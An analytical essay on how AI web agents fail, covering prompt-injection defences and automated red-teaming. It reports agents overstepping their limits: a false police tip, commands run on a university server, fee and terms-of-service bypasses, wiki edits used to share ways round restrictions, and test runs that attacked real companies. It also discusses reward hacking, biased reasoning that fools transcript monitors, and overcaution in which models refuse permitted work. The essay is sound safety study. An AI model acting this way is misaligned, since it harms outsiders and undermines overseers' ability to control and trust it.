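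Microsoft isolates untrusted text with another technique, spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. This also depends on how the model treats the text, so it makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that attackers who adapted to a defence could usually defeat it, even if it had done well against fixed attacks.

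A developer can instead enforce limits outside the model. Google assumes that no detector catches everything, so it also uses fixed rules to restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to. The model can't change those rules, even if planted text persuades it to try. But the rules don't stop an attacker who uses a permitted address.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, applies this principle to the whole task in a design called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks the agent to find a restaurant's address and email it to three friends. One model receives the request but never sees the web page. It writes a short program to fetch the page, extract the address and send it to the friends. A second model reads the page and returns the address, but it can't use any tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks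 where each piece of information came from, and checks it against security rules before every action.

A sentence planted on the page can't add a recipient or make the agent open another file, because the program already exists and the model that reads the page can't change it. That is a stronger assurance than a low failure rate, provided the rules are right and the software enforces them correctly. But CaMeL only controls what an agent does with information and can't verify that the information is true, so an attacker can still supply a false address, and the friends may go to the wrong restaurant.

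The restriction makes the agent somewhat less useful. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as handling email and bank accounts, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The loss might be greater on the open web, where an agent often has to read one page before it can decide what to do next. A request such as "do whatever the school's email asks" is even harder, because the user wants an outsider's text to determine the agent's actions. Somebody also has to write the security rules. Willison notes that defences that developers build into their applications don't help users who connect tools themselves.

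### Learning from live attackers

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 with several protections. According to Fortune (2025), these included systems for detecting and blocking attacks quickly, and a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins. Users soon demonstrated successful attacks anyway, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in a page's buttons.

Two months later, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams against people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It still defended the product, arguing that continually putting pressure on real systems, responding to failures and releasing fixes is a well-established way to make software secure. When OpenAI sees criminals use a new technique, it can copy it, train the agent against it and improve the other safeguards.

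Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from its own attacks, though. The company used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack Atlas. The model could try an injection on a simulated copy of the agent, study the agent's private reasoning and revise the attack before using it. It found strategies that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's human tests or in outside reports. OpenAI issued a security update in response, before it had seen criminals use these strategies. It later reported that GPT-Red, an internal attacker, had succeeded in 84% of the scenarios from a public contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. If internal attackers are that good, it is harder to justify exposing users to real attackers in order to discover new attacks.

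When Anthropic began its trial, it made the case for real use more directly, arguing that internal tests can't reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice. It has since said that its collection of attacks comes from automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. It hasn't said how many came from each, so we can't tell how much the 1,000 users contributed.

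Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a way to do more of this testing offline. Google built thousands of simulated websites for testing the agent in Chrome, and can plant attacks in their text, images or hidden labels at any point in a task. It considers testing on the public web potentially irresponsible because an agent with unrestricted access can cause harm. The simulation has to be convincing enough that the agent doesn't recognise it as a test. It can also only include attacks that Google's engineers have thought of or built a system to generate.

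Companies can learn about some of their agents' weaknesses from outside attackers without risking anyone's private data, because the attackers can use test accounts. Google pays researchers who report weaknesses, and Anthropic ran a one-week bounty in which red-teamers attacked Opus 4.8 live. But paid attackers can't show how common hostile pages are, which attacks criminals consider worthwhile, or whether ordinary users notice when something goes wrong. A company needs information from real use to learn those things, and it could publish the number of successful attacks it finds. Neither OpenAI's post on Atlas nor Anthropic's announcement of the extension's general release includes that number.

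Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn* reported in July 2026 that critics think the public shouldn't be supplying this information yet. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that some outside experts consider the risk "a feature not a bug". If they are right, further testing on users can reduce the risk but never eliminate it, and a company can't defend today's failures as a temporary step towards a complete fix.

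The volunteers in Anthropic's trial knew they were testing something. The company sought people without safety-critical or sensitive setups and advised them to avoid financial, legal and medical sites. OpenAI gives Atlas users similar advice, such as staying logged out when possible and avoiding broad instructions like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Following this advice makes an attack less likely to do harm, but it also gives up some of the convenience people use an agent for. People who have written to the user can't take these precautions, even though an attack could expose their messages, such as a medical letter a friend emailed two years ago.

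## Do mistakes on ordinary web tasks stay small?

An agent can also harm outsiders when nobody is attacking it and its task is innocent. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was trying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. This took no special skill, because anyone could use the form. The incident counts against the assumption, made by advocates of early exposure, that the failures of weak systems stay small.

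Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic first reviewed its cybersecurity tests, then extended the review to tests on real websites, its staff's use of Claude, and training environments that can reach the internet.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins during its security tests. The Tribune reports that, to Anthropic's knowledge, none of them involved customer data or the company's internal systems. Anthropic has not named the affected organisations, partly because they asked it not to, so outsiders can check few of the details.

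### What Claude did

The false tip is one of several cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Haiku 4.5 opened a police page about an unsolved murder. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, it wrote that it remembered someone matching the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. It left the name and contact fields blank. The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators.

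In another test, an unreleased research model had to complete a practice copy of a government application form. The copy wouldn't load, so the model went to the real application site and submitted the form there. Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form and stop before the final step. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page, according to *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

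The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic's agents had also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. The department didn't process them, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*. It is unclear whether any of the 20 came from the test with the practice form.

Anthropic's second category is running commands on somebody else's server, as Claude Mythos Preview did at a university when an analysis tool returned an error. The commands were only meant to finish a scientific calculation and probably used just a little computing time. But when a university learns that an outsider has run commands on its server, its staff have to check what else may have changed, which can take much longer than the calculation did.

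The third category is bypassing restrictions on access to data. In one case, a model obtained a government agency's data without paying the fee. Anyone could buy the data, so the agency lost some income but did not expose confidential information. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 needed data from a site that required visitors to accept its terms of use. ITmedia reports that the model got an application on the same site to accept the terms for it, then retrieved the data. The provider may now have a record of acceptance even though no person agreed to the terms.

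In the last category, some models used free link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of addresses that Claude's tool for opening web pages would accept. This put almost no burden on the services, but the models had defeated a restriction in Anthropic's own software by storing information on an outside site.

### What OpenAI's agents did

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). OpenAI's disclosures that month included more serious access than Anthropic's October cases. OpenAI's agents had reached non-public files on a portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, and probed US government sites. They had also moved 53 images belonging to users to outside hosts. OpenAI notified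 more than 100 organisations.

The agents left the most visible traces on public wikis. From May, agents doing timed research tasks discovered they could edit DSEWiki, a German site, although OpenAI had meant them only to read the internet. They used the wiki to exchange answers, discuss technical problems and share ways around their restrictions, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, and the researchers who investigated the site suspected about 17,000. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI kept quiet about this for weeks.

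Other investigators soon found more cases. According to Fortune (2026), agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, leaving links to help each other. They had also traded over 100 messages on text-sharing sites, many of them about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Reuters spoke to several investigators, who gave different counts of affected websites, all above ten, but it couldn't verify each claim.

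People disagree about how bad this was. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, called it an accidental cyberattack. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*, which carried the Reuters investigation, described the behaviour as closer to spam in some respects and not amounting to hacking. For the owner of a small wiki, the number of edits probably matters more than the label. At ten seconds to check and remove each edit, the chemistry teacher has about five minutes' work, but 15,000 edits would take a volunteer nearly 42 hours. Bulk tools could shorten that if volunteers can tell the agents' accounts from their readers'.

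The agents also used link shorteners at Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto, a habit that seemed trivial in Anthropic's report but had a more serious result here. OpenAI's agents requested one Vanderbilt news address tens of thousands of times, writing their queries about FBI crime data into a log that anyone could read. Fortune reports that one entry contained a user's access key. Anyone who found the key could have used the service in that person's name until the owner cancelled it, and the owner may not have known that an agent was using it.

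### How training could cause this

Anthropic attributes most of its cases to persistence, and suspects that some of its training rewarded that persistence. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that reward hacking has already caused real-world incidents, and cite OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack.

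Training could produce the habit. Suppose a training task gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, and the website the model needs is broken. If the model stops and reports the problem, it scores zero. Trying a workaround that succeeds one time in five scores 0.2 on average. Reinforcement learning will therefore make the model more likely to try the workaround, even though it usually fails.

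The model will apply this lesson to other websites too, because training over many thousands of tasks favours general habits that raise the score. Looking for another route when blocked is a very useful habit, and engineers want it when a page has moved or a program crashes. But the score is the same whether the model gets around a fault that the site's owner would gladly see fixed or a fee that the owner meant to charge. Unless some tasks penalise the model for ignoring a deliberate limit, or reward it for stopping at one, training does little to teach it to treat the two differently.

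Anthropic's November 2025 study is the best experimental evidence that such habits spread. The model first learned to cheat at programming tasks in environments where cheating worked, using information the researchers had given it. It went on to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools.

In one variation of that study, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat but didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. The model cheated in both cases, so the difference must have come from whether it had learned cheating as a violation. If the same is true on the web, a model that learns to bypass broken pages with its developer's permission might remain safe, while one that learns to bypass rules it was supposed to follow might also bypass other people's rules.

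The study also found that safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave better in them but left much of the problem in place when the model worked as an agent. This may be why Anthropic is now extending its alignment training beyond coding to web search and computer use, as The Tribune reports.

Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic began using link shorteners to get round restrictions, though probably nobody at either company set out to teach them that. A common pressure in training would explain the coincidence, as would the fact that both companies' models were trained on the same public web, where people describe such tricks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, had already identified cybersecurity evaluations as a source of pressure to persist and work around obstacles.

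None of this proves that rewards caused any particular incident. The November study used programming tasks, and the researchers had made sure the model knew how to cheat. A web agent might learn a milder habit or a different one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) says that discussion of how training makes a trait more or less common still relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and it proposes a way to measure the pressures involved. Researchers could use a similar method on web agents by varying the reward for stopping at a fee or a login page, then counting how often the model stops at a limit it has never seen.

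Rewarding the model for stopping is a remedy, but it can make the model stop too often. If the model in the example above earns 0.3 points for stopping and reporting a problem, it will score better on average by stopping whenever its chance of success is below 30%, even when the task is permitted and only difficult.

In November 2026, Anthropic spokesman Edwin Arbus said that during long jobs Claude sometimes follows rules it made up so strictly that it refuses actions it is allowed to take, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026). In a test of open-ended research tasks, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running the experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty sessions. It also left feasible programming work unfinished in 6 to 13% of sessions, compared with 4% for the earlier Fable 5.1. Anthropic saw similar excessive caution in models without its latest training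 changes, so its attempt to discourage workarounds may not be the cause. An agent that gives up on a harmless task has still failed, but users will notice that sooner than a stranger could repair a wiki damaged by an agent.

Penalising workarounds carries a separate risk. If a monitor lowers the score when it detects cheating in the model's attempts, training can favour cheating that the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues try to avoid this by confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. The method also prevented some cheating the monitor had missed, but they have tried it only with small models and simple monitors. Anthropic's plan to remove or repair the environments that reward workarounds avoids training against a monitor, but the company has to find those environments first.

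### Unclear instructions and misread pages

Training rewards explain some of Anthropic's cases much better than others. They explain the false tip poorly, because nothing was blocking the task. Claude had to invent example tasks on random pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general. A model that followed those instructions literally could have filled in the police form just as it might a brochure request.

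Some press accounts merge two tests. UA.News, for example, reports that the instruction to stop before submission applied to the run that produced the tip. But the passage of Anthropic's report that The Pulse of NH quotes shows that the tip came from a task with looser rules. The distinction matters because a model that disobeys an explicit order needs a different remedy from one that never received the order.

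Anthropic interprets the invented sighting as example content, not an attempt to deceive the police, according to Search Engine Journal. That seems plausible, since people testing a form often type made-up text into it, and the model had no evident reason to seek a detective's attention. Still, most people would understand that a homicide page is the wrong place for test text and that a false witness statement is destructive. Better instructions would probably have prevented this tip, but nobody can list every form that a sensible person would leave alone.

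Haiku 4.5 seems to have misread the site when it submitted forms while expecting another page. Many sites show a summary and a second button before anything becomes final, so this was an ordinary mistake about how a website works. More persistence wouldn't have helped, since the task was to stop. A more capable model might make this mistake less often.

More than one thing could have caused the model to go to the real site when the practice copy of the form failed to load. Going there got it around an obstacle, which is what the reward explanation predicts. But the model may also have concluded that it was supposed to use the real form for the test. Asking the model wouldn't settle the question, because, as Anthropic warns, a model's explanations of its actions don't reliably reveal its motives.

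The university server incident is much harder to blame on bad instructions or a misread page. The model received an error, looked for another way and used a flaw to run its calculation. The incidents with the paid data and OpenAI's wikis are similar, since the agents got past obstacles to finishing their tasks. In the wiki case, the read-only setup OpenAI had relied on also failed.

Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same task many times with small changes. If agents misread pages, they should submit the wrong form about as often when everything works as when something is broken. If training has taught them to work around obstacles, the mistakes should appear mainly when the intended route fails. If unclear instructions are the cause, a clear prohibition should prevent most of the mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute did something like the last test with GPT-6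 Astra, and a more explicit ban on internet access prevented nearly all of its simulated attacks on outside projects. But Haiku 4.5 submitted despite clear instructions to stop before doing so.

### Small harm and lucky escapes

The cases differ in how much harm they could have done and in whether anyone can repair it. The table lists them roughly from least to most serious, based on both what happened and what could plausibly have followed.

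| Case | Harm to others | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude uses link shorteners | Clutter on free services | Yes, by deleting the links |
| Claude reaches paid government data | A lost fee | Yes, Anthropic can pay it |
| Claude sends 20 incomplete visa applications | A little staff time at most | Yes, officials can discard them |
| OpenAI's agents edit a German wiki over 15,000 times | Spoiled pages and many hours of checking | Mostly, but volunteers don't get their time back |
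| Claude runs commands on a university server | Computing time and a security check | Probably, once the university knows |
| OpenAI's agents expose a user's access key | Possible misuse of the user's account | The owner can cancel the key but not reverse earlier misuse |
| Claude sends a false murder tip | None known, but possibly a misdirected investigation | Only before the police act on it |
| OpenAI's agents move 53 user images to outside hosts | Loss of privacy | Only if nobody has copied them |
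| OpenAI's agents reach non-public Medicare files | Loss of confidentiality | No |

The false tip had so little effect largely by luck. Officials haven't explained why it went to spam, and Anthropic had done nothing to make that happen. If it hadn't gone to spam, the person who normally reviews tips before the police pass them on might still have rejected an anonymous message with no contact details. But people who investigate old murders can't ignore every vague lead. If this one had reached them, they might have spent days on it or begun to suspect somebody who lived near the street it mentioned.

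The visa applications were harmless because they were incomplete. A more competent agent might have filled in every field, and an official would then have had to process applications for 20 fictional travellers. The agent's weakness limited the damage here, as advocates of early exposure would expect, but with the access key the outcome depended on who happened to read an obscure log.

The server case is different because the model could have done more than it did. It was able to run commands on a stranger's machine, and it used that ability for a calculation. The damage was limited because the model's purpose was harmless, and that protection would disappear if a task gave an agent a reason to delete or copy something.

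These cases only partly support the claim that weak systems fail in small ways. An agent that can only read pages usually needs some skill to do serious harm. Once it can submit forms, the size of a mistake depends largely on who receives the form, and any agent that can fill in a web form can send a tip about a murder or a visa application. Part of the problem was that Haiku 4.5 was too weak to navigate a confirmation page reliably. Minor acts can also do real harm when there are many of them, as the German wiki shows. A developer that wants early failures to stay small would therefore have to limit what its agents can submit, and how often, as well as choosing a weak model.

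### Counts without a rate

We can't work out how often agents go wrong from a list of incidents or a total of 15,000 edits. According to ITmedia, Anthropic runs its evaluation tasks hundreds or thousands of times, partly to find rare behaviour. Five mistaken submissions would be 1% of 500 runs but only 0.1% of 5,000. The edits by OpenAI's agents are even harder to interpret because the agents told each other what they had found. They can't be counted as separate failures, since one agent's discovery may account for thousands of them.

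Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of 481 million transcripts, which the company narrowed to 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. The most serious cases were four break-ins, or about one per 2.3 million of the narrowed set. But a web address in a transcript doesn't prove that the model was online. The scan also set out to find cases at least as severe as the break-ins, so it gives no rate for false tips or unpaid fees.

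Anthropic's monitoring provides rough figures for lesser misbehaviour. Claude Mythos Preview circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions and made unauthorised data transfers in fewer than 0.0002%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card. If each completion is one step in a longer job and the steps are independent, a rate of 0.01% would produce at least one circumvention in about 2% of 200-step jobs. The true figure could be much lower, or higher if the monitor misses cases.

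OpenAI's early test of Operator is unusually useful because it counted errors in a fixed number of ordinary tasks. Five of the 13 errors, more than a third, were possibly severe or hard to undo, even though the model was weak and its tasks resembled those of everyday users.

A short list of harmless incidents can't rule out a similar proportion of serious ones elsewhere. If a developer finds twelve independent mistakes and none does serious harm, the 95% upper bound on the share of mistakes that are serious is 1 − 0.05^(1/12), or about 22%, by the same reasoning as for clean test sessions. To bring that bound below 1%, the developer would need about 300 harmless mistakes in a row. The Philadelphia tip shouldn't count as one of them, because a spam filter caught it.

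## Do the failures of weaker models prepare developers for stronger ones?

An early failure is useful to a developer only if its lessons still apply to the next, more capable model. The security tests of 2026 offer a way to check this, because several generations of models reached outsiders' systems during the tests. The results suggest that lessons about how to set up a test last well if someone notices the failure, but that lessons about how a model will behave are much less dependable.

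### Four incidents in supposedly offline tests

On 9 September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving seven test runs and four versions of Claude. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a practice system and find hidden information. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that Irregular, an outside testing company, built all four exercises. The instructions wrongly described Claude as offline and didn't specify which systems it could attack. The models ran without the safeguards that block hacking in Anthropic's public products.

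The runs took between 10 and 34 hours each, and the harm varied:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. It did this in four separate runs, and in the worst of them it downloaded users' data and deleted records.
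- A research model that Anthropic uses internally broke into one outside company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company's name.
- Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model also got into a security company's database.

When Anthropic disclosed three of these incidents in July, it called them closer to operational failures. The models had often described the internet as simulated, so the company concluded they had attacked real targets by mistake. Six weeks later it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said. A developer that had accepted the July explanation would have corrected the network settings and seen little reason to change the models.

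The September assessment identifies two faults in the Claude models. One is what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no sign that the models worked with other agents, hid evidence or pursued any goal of their own beyond the exercise.

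### Re-running the transcripts

Anthropic's researchers tested these explanations by cutting a transcript off at a chosen point, changing something the model had seen, and letting the model continue from there many times. In the longer replays, another model simulated the outside systems. If a change made the attack less common, the researchers could infer that the evidence they had changed mattered.

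The clearest sign of biased reasoning came when the researchers took the results Mythos 5 had received from the systems it contacted and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated such evidence as real at only three points, or about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise a real system but mostly failed to do so in the middle of its task. The internal research model had the same fault to a lesser degree. It labelled 31% of its evidence as real while examining the question, compared with 66% for a fresh copy.

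To test for recklessness, the researchers strengthened the signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software. The model then said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have prevented many more of the attacks.

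Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan only when it was told outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. When the model conceded that its actions might do real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

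Opus 4.7, by contrast, generally recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise's organisers had arranged for the company to take part. Proof that the business had existed for years made almost no difference to the attacks. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and in those it mostly just read pages. A firmer note in the model's instructions stopped the access completely.

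With Mythos 5, a reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but 40% of the time once the model had taken three more turns. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. A rule that appears once, at the start of a 20-hour run, could therefore become much less effective as the run continues. A developer who had studied only Opus 4.7 might reasonably have decided that a clear rule about authorisation was enough.

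Another remedy worked very well on the internal research model. The model's practice target had shut down, making the exercise impossible, and the model had started searching for other systems. When the researchers gave it a way to end the task without a penalty, it gave up within four turns of losing the target in every replay. In the original run, it had stopped after recognising a real company, but that may have been luck, since it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

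Anthropic also used tools meant to interpret a model's internal activity, and found some hints that Mythos 5 had registered the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. The company considers this evidence inconclusive because the tools can produce false explanations. The replays also have weaknesses, since they begin with the model already misbehaving, which may encourage it to continue, and other language models graded most of the results.

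Outside confirmation is still missing. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR access to the transcripts and to staff for at least eight weeks, but METR's findings on the four incidents don't appear to be public yet. In October, METR researchers published a narrower *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They based it only on a report Anthropic wrote in August, described the review as relatively lightweight, and worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. METR's November study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is also separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

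### How later models compare

Anthropic then simulated the situation by giving models an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. A second set of tests used ordinary software and data work that a model couldn't finish without probing the boundary of its simulated sandbox. The table gives Anthropic's results for both sets.

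| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The sandbox results are encouraging because the newest models do best. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst on this test too, although Sonnet 4.6 is higher on the company's own chart.

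The other column is harder to interpret. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful action far less often than Mythos 5, but somewhat more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which are older and less capable. If Anthropic ran each model 150 times, chance could plausibly explain the nine-point difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, but not the 51-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The figures are therefore clearer evidence of recovery from one unusually bad model than of steady progress.

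Anthropic warns against taking either the 80% or the 30% as a forecast. The software running the test actively tries to provoke misbehaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Nobody knows how often real users give an agent an impossible task with unclear permissions. The newer models also took harmful action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. They may have noticed, for example, that another language model had written the messages supposedly sent by people. A model that attacks only systems it has correctly identified as fake is less worrying, but the January-to-July incidents show that a model can badly misjudge whether a system is real.

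The researchers also put newer models into the original transcripts, just before the harmful decisions. Mythos 5.1 declined to continue about 75 to 85% of the time in each of the three transcripts. But an improvement in one situation didn't guarantee an improvement in a similar one. Opus 5 always declined in the transcript from Mythos 5 but almost never in the one from the internal research model, where it did worse than the model that had caused the incident.

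A lower failure rate may not mean less harm, either. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Claude Mythos* in April that a more capable model will probably get more important work and less supervision. If a successor fails a third as often but each failure does four times as much damage, expected harm rises by a third.

### A British test with internet access

The four Anthropic incidents began with a false statement about internet access, which might have confused the models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a test in July 2026 without that complication. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools for a hacking exercise. It also turned off the developers' filters against misuse.

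AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

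Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and Sol in one of its 35. These runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused material that earlier agents had left online. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete the exercise without breaking its limits, but agents also broke those limits when they had everything they needed.

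The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs. A team that had tested only those five would have had no obvious reason to close the connection. Similarly, AISI's experience with weaker models seems to have made it less careful with stronger ones. It had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier generations, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. It also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, because such instructions hadn't clearly been necessary before.

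AISI and Anthropic followed this up in October. Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83% of replays from a particular point, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI also found that Mythos 5 continued after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. In Anthropic's September replays, one plain statement about a live system had made it drop its original plan. So a warning that works in one situation may fail in another, even with the same model.

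### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest incident of the summer was the July break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. After a six-day investigation at OpenAI, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test's scoring software worked. OpenAI told ITPro that it had found nothing else of the same severity or scale (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*).

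OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes on a German wiki since May, an earlier and less harmful form of the same behaviour. It isn't clear whether anyone at the company knew about the wiki before July, so the company may have missed this warning rather than ignored it. But Habryka had described the general danger of agents storing information where their developer can't erase it four years earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought METR's account matched long-standing predictions on more levels than he had considered possible. He criticised OpenAI's own report for including too little about the company's decisions and safety culture.

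This kind of failure is also hard to learn from because developers can't trust every record of what an agent did. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed.

### What carried over from milder failures

Anthropic had already reported both of the faults in its September assessment in system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical and then found reasons to take part in it. Claude Mythos Preview had searched a computer for users' passwords and keys to get its work done. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as worse cases of known problems rather than a new kind of misalignment. This supports the claim that dangerous failures first appear in milder forms.

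Older lessons about training probably helped as well. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in 2025, had a habit of reward hacking that Anthropic discovered late, and the company has been building tools to detect such habits ever since. In August 2026, Anthropic tested whether this work mattered by training a model on 80 flawed environments of the kind it tries to remove. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did. The simulation was easy, so it measured willingness more than skill.

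The improvement in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 is weaker evidence that Anthropic learned from these particular incidents. Both models show little biased reasoning in the company's tests, with average scores of about 1.7 and 1.6 on a scale where 1 is best, compared with about 4 for Mythos 5. But Anthropic hadn't been following biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents, so the lower scores must have come mostly from changes it made for other reasons.

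Anthropic also failed to predict how badly Mythos 5 would behave, despite knowing about the milder failures. Before release, it rated the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in the later simulation Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about twice as often. The worst behaviour appeared in a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether it was real. The earlier audits had never included such an exercise.

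Anthropic had even seen a small warning. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. The version without that practice did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake, and a later experiment supports this. A copy of the model that was trained more on such tasks from the midpoint onwards averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

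Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training data and didn't find a single one. Mild biased reasoning appeared in 2 to 4% of training attempts and didn't increase as training went on. Its rate also didn't predict which model would be dangerous. Late in training, the rate was 2.0% for Mythos 5 but 2.7% for Opus 5 and 2.5% for Mythos 5.1, the two models that later behaved much better. Expecting large failures in proportion to small ones would have ranked the models incorrectly.

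One safeguard also worked better on the weaker model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic has a monitor that reads transcripts after a run, including the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic tried it on these incidents, it flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had written so often that everything was simulated that the monitor treated the attack as simulated too. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions. Filters that looked for hacking, regardless of what the model said it believed, would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic tested them on. Controls that check a model's actions seem to carry over to a new model better than controls that rely on the model's own account.

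The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that developers should rely more on staged deployment and live monitoring than on tests before release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, while staff were using the model under monitoring. This is a good argument for watching each model closely, but it implies that developers have to learn a strong model's faults from the strong model itself.

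### The warning from January

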